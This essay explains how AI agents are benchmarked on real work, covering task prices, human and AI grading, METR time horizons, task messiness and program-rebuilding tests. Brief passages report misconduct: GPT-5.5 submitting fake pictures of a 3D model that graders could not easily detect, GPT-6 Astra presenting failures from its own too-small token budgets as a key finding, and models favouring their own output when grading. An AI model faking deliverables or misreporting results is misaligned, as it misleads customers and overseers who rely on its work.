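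The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The July score belongs to Claude Fable 5, which attempted 218 of the 240 projects before American export controls interrupted the run. Its score works out to 35 acceptable results. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

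Some of this progress came from giving the agents more resources. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip and a second agent that played a demanding customer, opening the files and sending bad work back. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the others up to $50. Fable 5's tokens cost more, so its larger budget didn't necessarily buy more work, but the comparison isn't perfectly even.

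### Price as a measure of difficulty

A job's price is roughly the hours it takes multiplied by an hourly wage, which depends on how many people can do the work and where they live. The averages for the Remote Labor Index work out to about $22 an hour, and those for GDPval to about $45. The same ten-hour job would therefore cost $220 at one rate and $450 at the other, but would be equally hard for a model.

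Jobs with the same price can also differ greatly in difficulty for AI agents. Suppose two customers each pay $200, one for an interactive chart and the other for a floor plan based on a sketch. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents did well at writing code for interactive charts but produced floor plans that didn't match the sketches. The price doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on how long a person takes and what that person could earn elsewhere.

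Scores also suggest that the price of a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI models. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time, about the length of an APEX-Agents task, could cost more than the average project in the Remote Labor Index. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on both tests, with 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The tests use different graders and harnesses, which may explain some of the gap, but based on price alone, we would have expected almost no gap.

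The Remote Labor Index can be used to compare the share of projects each agent completed with the share of the money it would have earned. The table uses the scores at release, and the numbers of projects are calculated from those scores.

| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects | Share of total price | Average price of completed projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% | $287 |
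| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.9% | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.8% | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 0.1% | $105 |

Every agent earned a smaller share of the money than of the projects, but this may not mean that cheap projects are easier. A few projects that cost thousands of dollars pull the average price up to $633, while the median is $200. For three of the six agents, the completed projects cost more than $200 on average, and for the other three they cost less. The agents mostly succeeded on projects with ordinary prices, and with so few successes, they could easily have missed the handful of very expensive ones by chance.

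Price also depends on hours, and the evidence on whether longer jobs are harder for AI is mixed. 新智元 reports that in the July results, the time a project took people did not predict whether AI could do it. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

The results on APEX-Agents suggest the opposite. Its law tasks take an estimated 2.4 hours on average and its banking tasks 1.4 hours, so the law tasks would cost more unless bankers earned about 75% more per hour. But the best score in Mercor's breakdown by profession, which doesn't yet include Gemini 4 Argon, is 67.9% in law and 55.7% in banking. Many banking tasks ask for a single number that depends on a long chain of calculations, so a model that gets one step wrong may score zero.

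Price may be a rough guide to difficulty among similar tasks but a poor one across different kinds of work. Estimated prices add further errors. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* reports an average estimated price of $306 for its test of more than 1,100 programming tasks. It gives their total value as about $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at that average would be worth only about $340,000.

Prices should also fall once AI can do the work. If a model can make an acceptable chart for $5, few customers will keep paying a freelancer $200. A test that updated its prices would then label the chart as easy, but models could already make it by then, so the label would be of little use as a prediction.

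Mazeika and colleagues keep the original prices and measure the saving, which they call "autoflation":

Autoflation = 1 − (cost of all projects by the cheapest acceptable method ÷ cost of all projects by freelancers)

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and AI can do only the $200 one, for $5. The cheapest way to get all three now costs $805 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 19.5%. If AI could instead do only the $700 project, also for $5, autoflation would be 69.5%, although AI would still be able to do only one of the three. Price is therefore useful for measuring what AI's abilities are worth to customers, even where it is a poor measure of difficulty.

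### Judging the work as a customer would

For the Remote Labor Index, three people compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that work could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

The graders' reported agreement rate of 94.4% is weak evidence that they can recognise good work, because graders will usually agree when almost all the work is bad. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time. A second exercise gives better evidence. Graders compared work by two agents and said which was better, or that neither was. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

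In GDPval, professionals judge which of two pieces of work is better without being told who produced them. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A customer might still accept work that loses such a comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of the ratings, they thought the model's work was better than the human version. In about 29%, they called it bad or catastrophic, and in the remaining half, roughly, it was usable but weaker. A model could therefore satisfy many customers and still have a low score on GDPval.

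Human grading is expensive and must be repeated for every new model. Grading all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index takes about 137 hours, at an average of 11.4 minutes per verdict. For GDPval, each model attempted the 220 public tasks three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons that took more than an hour each. At the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues use, this grading costs over $90,000 per model, nearly as much as it cost to create GPQA.

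A model can grade far more cheaply than people can, but how well it grades depends on what it has to judge. APEX-Agents grades each task on about four specific criteria, such as whether the answer gives the right price-to-earnings ratio. The grading model agreed with people on 98.5% of 747 judgments.

The grading model wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that people had passed, and such errors can add up when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. If the errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would fail about 7% of the time. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because the model correctly passed all 480 of the experts' own answers.

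Grading by AI models worked much worse on the Remote Labor Index. AI graders overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, although they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. A grader that can't use the professional software is likely to miss this kind of deception. GDPval's automated grader is between the two in reliability. It agrees with people 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than people agree with one another.

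### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

An organisation can also test models on its own work, where staff already know what they would accept from a colleague. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 such tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

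*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the two newest. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

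A model that averages 82% can't necessarily take over 82% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier criteria, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of the October results if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most of the experiment may have been fine, but its conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it.

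The finding that no model met the standard also depends on which tasks are in the test. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, it will always be able to report that models fail the rest. A running count of removed tasks would show the progress that this finding leaves out.

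The 17-point gap is harder to interpret. It could mean that standard benchmarks overlook something that matters in Epoch AI's work, such as picking out the most important result. But with so few tasks, one or two different results could shift the average a lot. Models can also rank differently on other kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be worth their price, and left out others that GDPval covers, such as government and real estate.

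Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Having models grade tasks like these would therefore be risky, even though staff time limits how many tasks Epoch AI can use.

### Work that is hard to turn into a test

Much paid work is confidential. The Remote Labor Index could include only projects that freelancers were willing and authorised to share, and GDPval leaves out tasks that involve personal data or proprietary software. Epoch AI could use its own work because it didn't need a customer's permission. A bank or law firm could do the same in private, but outsiders couldn't check the result.

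Test-builders also leave out work that is hard to grade. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes physical work, programming that graders can't easily inspect in a web browser, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. It also excludes tutoring and project management, because a model would have to deal with other people.

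Even the jobs that remain lose much of their context. A freelancer can ask what the customer meant, show a draft and respond to complaints. In the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, the model gets one set of instructions and delivers one result. The instructions may also be clearer than a real customer's. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

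APEX-Agents makes the search for information more realistic by adding duplicate files and unrelated projects. But a model still lacks the knowledge an employee picks up over months, such as which colleague's figures are reliable. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores on these tests to mean that people will delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that AI can take over whole jobs.

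Tasks taken from real work also go out of date. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are written from a point in time that has since passed, according to Brand and Burnham. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. The professional had to forecast what would happen, but a model with web access can now look it up.

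## Difficulty from length, scale and messiness

A task can also be hard because of its length, scale or messiness. Length is the time a skilled person needs to finish it. Scale is the amount of material it involves, such as the number of lines in a program. A task is messy if the goal is unclear, information is missing, conditions change along the way, or there is no quick way to tell whether a step worked.

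A programmer may spend two weeks hunting for a fault and then fix it by changing one line, so the task is long but small. Sorting ten million names is a large task but takes only minutes on a computer. Choosing between two good job candidates takes an afternoon and a few pages of reading, but it is messy because the employer may not learn for a year whether the choice was right. People can set all of these tasks without any knowledge that a model lacks.

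### The time horizon

METR measures length with what it calls a time horizon, the length of task, in human working hours, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this isn't how long a model can keep working, and that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times. If two people finish in 4 and 9 hours, the task counts as √(4 × 9), or 6 hours. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for any task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

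ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes. α is higher for better models, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are p/(1 − p). At even odds the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

If t is in hours and α and β are both 0.69, the horizon is two hours, and each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success.

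| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | Even | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours but an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant for someone who needs reliable work.

The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chances on individual tasks of that length can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently separated the tasks it could do from the ones it couldn't.

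### Twelve hours or sixty

GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. In early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the full range of that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally.

The range is so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model failed. The best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the 228 tasks, and METR (2026) reports that only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point.

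Without longer tasks, the estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model solves 80% of eight-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1, and no longer tasks are available. If the odds halve with each doubling of task length, they become even after two doublings, at 32 hours. If the odds take two doublings to halve, they become even after four, at 128 hours. Both curves fit the 80% result at eight hours.

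This has already caused problems. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in how it fitted the curve lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update uses a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length, or time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

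### Where the human times come from

A time horizon can't be more accurate than the human times it is based on, and for long tasks those are often estimates. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. Long tasks are hard to time because hiring people for a week is expensive and many of them fail the task.

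Even METR's measured times make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because its average (a geometric mean) leaves out failed attempts. If two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours and two others give up after 12, the average is 6 hours, even though the two who gave up would have needed more than 12, if they could have finished at all.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation with these uncertainties included. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

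That is reassuring about the trend only if the errors are about the same for short and long tasks. Suppose the horizon actually rises from 5 hours to 20 in eight months, which is two doublings. If the estimates are right for five-hour tasks but double the true value for 20-hour ones, the horizon seems to rise from 5 hours to 40, which is three doublings. The doubling time then appears to be less than three months instead of four. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced an uneven error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to check.

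The times also depend on who does the work. METR's testers start with no knowledge of the project, much like a new freelancer. METR says its times probably overstate how long the work would take someone who already knew the project, so a model with a horizon of one work week can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a week.

### Whether length makes a task hard

Longer tasks are harder for models on average. But Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the length of task that models could complete from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

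METR's typical long task is like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

Even when the steps depend on one another, length matters much less if a model can check each one. Suppose a task has 500 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If one mistake ruins the result and the model can't detect it, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If instead a test after each step catches every mistake and the model gets one retry, a step fails only when both attempts do, or once in 10,000 times. The chance of success then rises to 95%. With two retries per step, it is over 99.9%.

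Both versions would take a person about the same time, but a model would nearly always fail the first and nearly always pass the second. The actual difference will be smaller, because real checks miss some mistakes and a model that misunderstands a step may get it wrong on every try. Even so, the calculation shows why long tasks with good automatic tests may be easier than they look.

Horizons also vary by subject. METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because the models saw poorly. At a ratio of 40, a model that succeeded on half of two-hour programming tasks would reach the same success rate only on three-minute tasks on screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

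### Puzzles of any size

An author can sometimes make a task larger by changing a single number. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The author can always add another disc, and can check any solution with a few lines of code.

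In June 2025, researchers at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test models that reason at length before answering. The models solved the small versions but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, even when the prompt gave the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room for more. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

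Alex Lawsen replied that the test partly measured how much a model could write. Models had to list every move, and some stopped early and wrote that the list would be too long. When he asked for a program that would produce the moves, several models solved the fifteen-disc version. He also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so no model could pass them.

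Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles and about the largest towers. If each move takes seven tokens, fifteen discs need about 230,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models could use. But a limit on output can't be the whole explanation, because the models already failed nearly every time with ten discs, which need only about 7,000 tokens.

Small slips could explain much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 77% chance of completing eight discs without an error, but only a 36% chance with ten. Such a model may have the right method, but it can't reliably carry out a thousand moves without checking them. This is a real weakness, though a much narrower one than an inability to reason.

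Letting models write code removes this weakness, but it also removes most of the puzzle's difficulty. Adding discs makes the puzzle larger but not more varied, so the same short program works for ten discs or twenty. An author who wants size to make a question hard for a model that can write code needs a larger object whose parts differ from one another.

### Rebuilding a program

Large computer programs are such objects. In MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI built with METR, models rebuild command-line programs. The model gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but it can't see the source code. If the documentation is unclear, the model can run the copy on any input and check the output.

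The task's author doesn't have to write a solution, since running the original program gives the right output for any input. To make a harder task, the author picks a bigger program. The smallest programs have about ten lines, and Adamczewski thinks they could be as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions. However, a program with ten times as many lines isn't necessarily ten times as hard to rebuild.

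On Epoch AI's podcast, recorded before the release, Adamczewski said that the hardest task models could definitely do was recreating a program that converts Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, into web pages. The original program has about 16,000 lines of C. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks for the task, but called this estimate extremely speculative.

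Models had not yet finished the largest programs, which had around 100,000 lines and included Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024. The models made substantial progress with up to a billion tokens, far more than they can hold in memory at once, by repeatedly summarizing their earlier work. Adamczewski's best guess was that they would finish with more tokens, but he was very unsure. A failure at a fixed token limit may therefore show only that the limit was too low, much as with the longest lists of moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

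These results fit the calculation with 500 steps. A model can compare its program with the original after every change, so it can find mistakes and measure how much is left to do. Rebuilding a program may therefore be very clean work even if it takes weeks. The models may also have remembered some of the code, because the source code of many such programs is public and could be in their training data.

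The same podcast discusses an Anthropic experiment in which AI wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Adamczewski had the impression that Nicholas Carlini, who ran the experiment, stopped it when progress seemed to stall and attempts to make the compiler faster were introducing bugs. The experiment may also have reached a $20,000 budget. Burnham suggests asking for a compiler that works as well and as efficiently as the common ones. Success would still be easy to measure, but it would require much more than matching a program's output.

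Test-builders can also make a test harder by adding as much text as they like. Early tests that did this filled a model's memory with material, much of it artificial, and required the model to keep track of it all, often without tools. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*, Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos scored 80% on one of these tests, GraphWalks, where no earlier model had reached 40%. Burnham thinks such tests may be nearly exhausted as a source of difficulty.

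Burnham is more hopeful about using a long run of card games, such as Magic: The Gathering, as the task. By METR's definition, a hundred separate games would be one short task done a hundred times. They become a long task if the player has to learn from each game, because play in the last one then depends on all the others. Burnham thinks the evidence suggests that models can't learn this way as people do, but he calls that evidence patchy.

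### Rating how messy a task is

METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), tried to measure messiness. It scored tasks on 16 yes-or-no factors, such as whether the task used up a limited resource or required real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

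Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate roughly 8 percentage points lower, so a model with a 60% chance on a clean task might have about a 36% chance on one of the same length with three more points. However, performance was improving at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. The ratings provide no evidence about tasks above 8 points, where much of ordinary professional work probably lies.

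A test made mostly of clean tasks will therefore overstate how well models do on tasks of a given length. Suppose half of all two-hour tasks are clean and half are messy, and a model completes 80% of the clean ones and 20% of the messy ones. Its true success rate on two-hour tasks is 50%, but it will score 80% on a test that uses only clean ones.

Data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI suggests that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success on real work inside the two companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, by Faisal's account, and the extrapolated ones were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

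Messiness probably explains part of this gap, but the two sides of the comparison also differ in other ways. Staff who know a project finish a task faster than METR's outsiders would, so the same task counts as shorter. If they needed a quarter of the time, this alone would account for a factor of four and leave a gap of about eight to tenfold. The extrapolated horizons in Naam's comparison are also inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index, not measured directly. OpenAI agrees about the direction of the gap, reporting that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set.

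### Why messy work is hard to grade

A program can grade a thousand attempts at a clean task overnight. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. If a specialist paid $100 an hour had to spend half an hour grading each run, the work would take 500 hours and cost $50,000.

Graders may also disagree about what the task was. If a manager asks for "something useful on our competitors", one grader may want a table of prices and another a warning about a new product. An author can prevent this by stating exactly what the answer must contain, but this removes a large part of the difficulty, since the model no longer has to work that out. If conditions change over time, a model tested in May also faces a different task from one tested in November.

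METR has started to use such tasks anyway. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days to test how much the model might speed up AI research, and relied on five demanding tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly, which a program can score. Another used philosophical and other conceptual arguments that people had already rated.

If people rate arguments beforehand, a program can mark a model's judgment on this messy task by comparing its ratings with theirs. The raters have to be good judges, because a model that judged arguments better than they did would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. So far, models have rated arguments less well than people do, according to Newsroom America.

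METR's staff couldn't use any of the AI evaluations that models designed. But by the same account, they rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show that models have improved but not how fast, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. METR's Matt Putz says such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and METR has only a few of them.

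CRUX, a collaboration of researchers, goes further and runs tests "in real-world environments where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded". It also collects earlier one-off experiments of this kind. In one that Burnham mentions, an Epoch AI researcher tried to get AI to do his own job, which included rebuilding the interactive website of an economic model and turning a dataset into a publishable article.

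A trial like this can show where a model went wrong, which a percentage can't, and one clear success proves that the work is possible for AI. A failure is much less informative, because a model that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of failing any single trial. Even ten failures in a row are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to 26%. Ten trials of a week-long job would take serious effort to set up and judge, and the length of task that models can handle would double again in less than four months, by METR's latest estimate.
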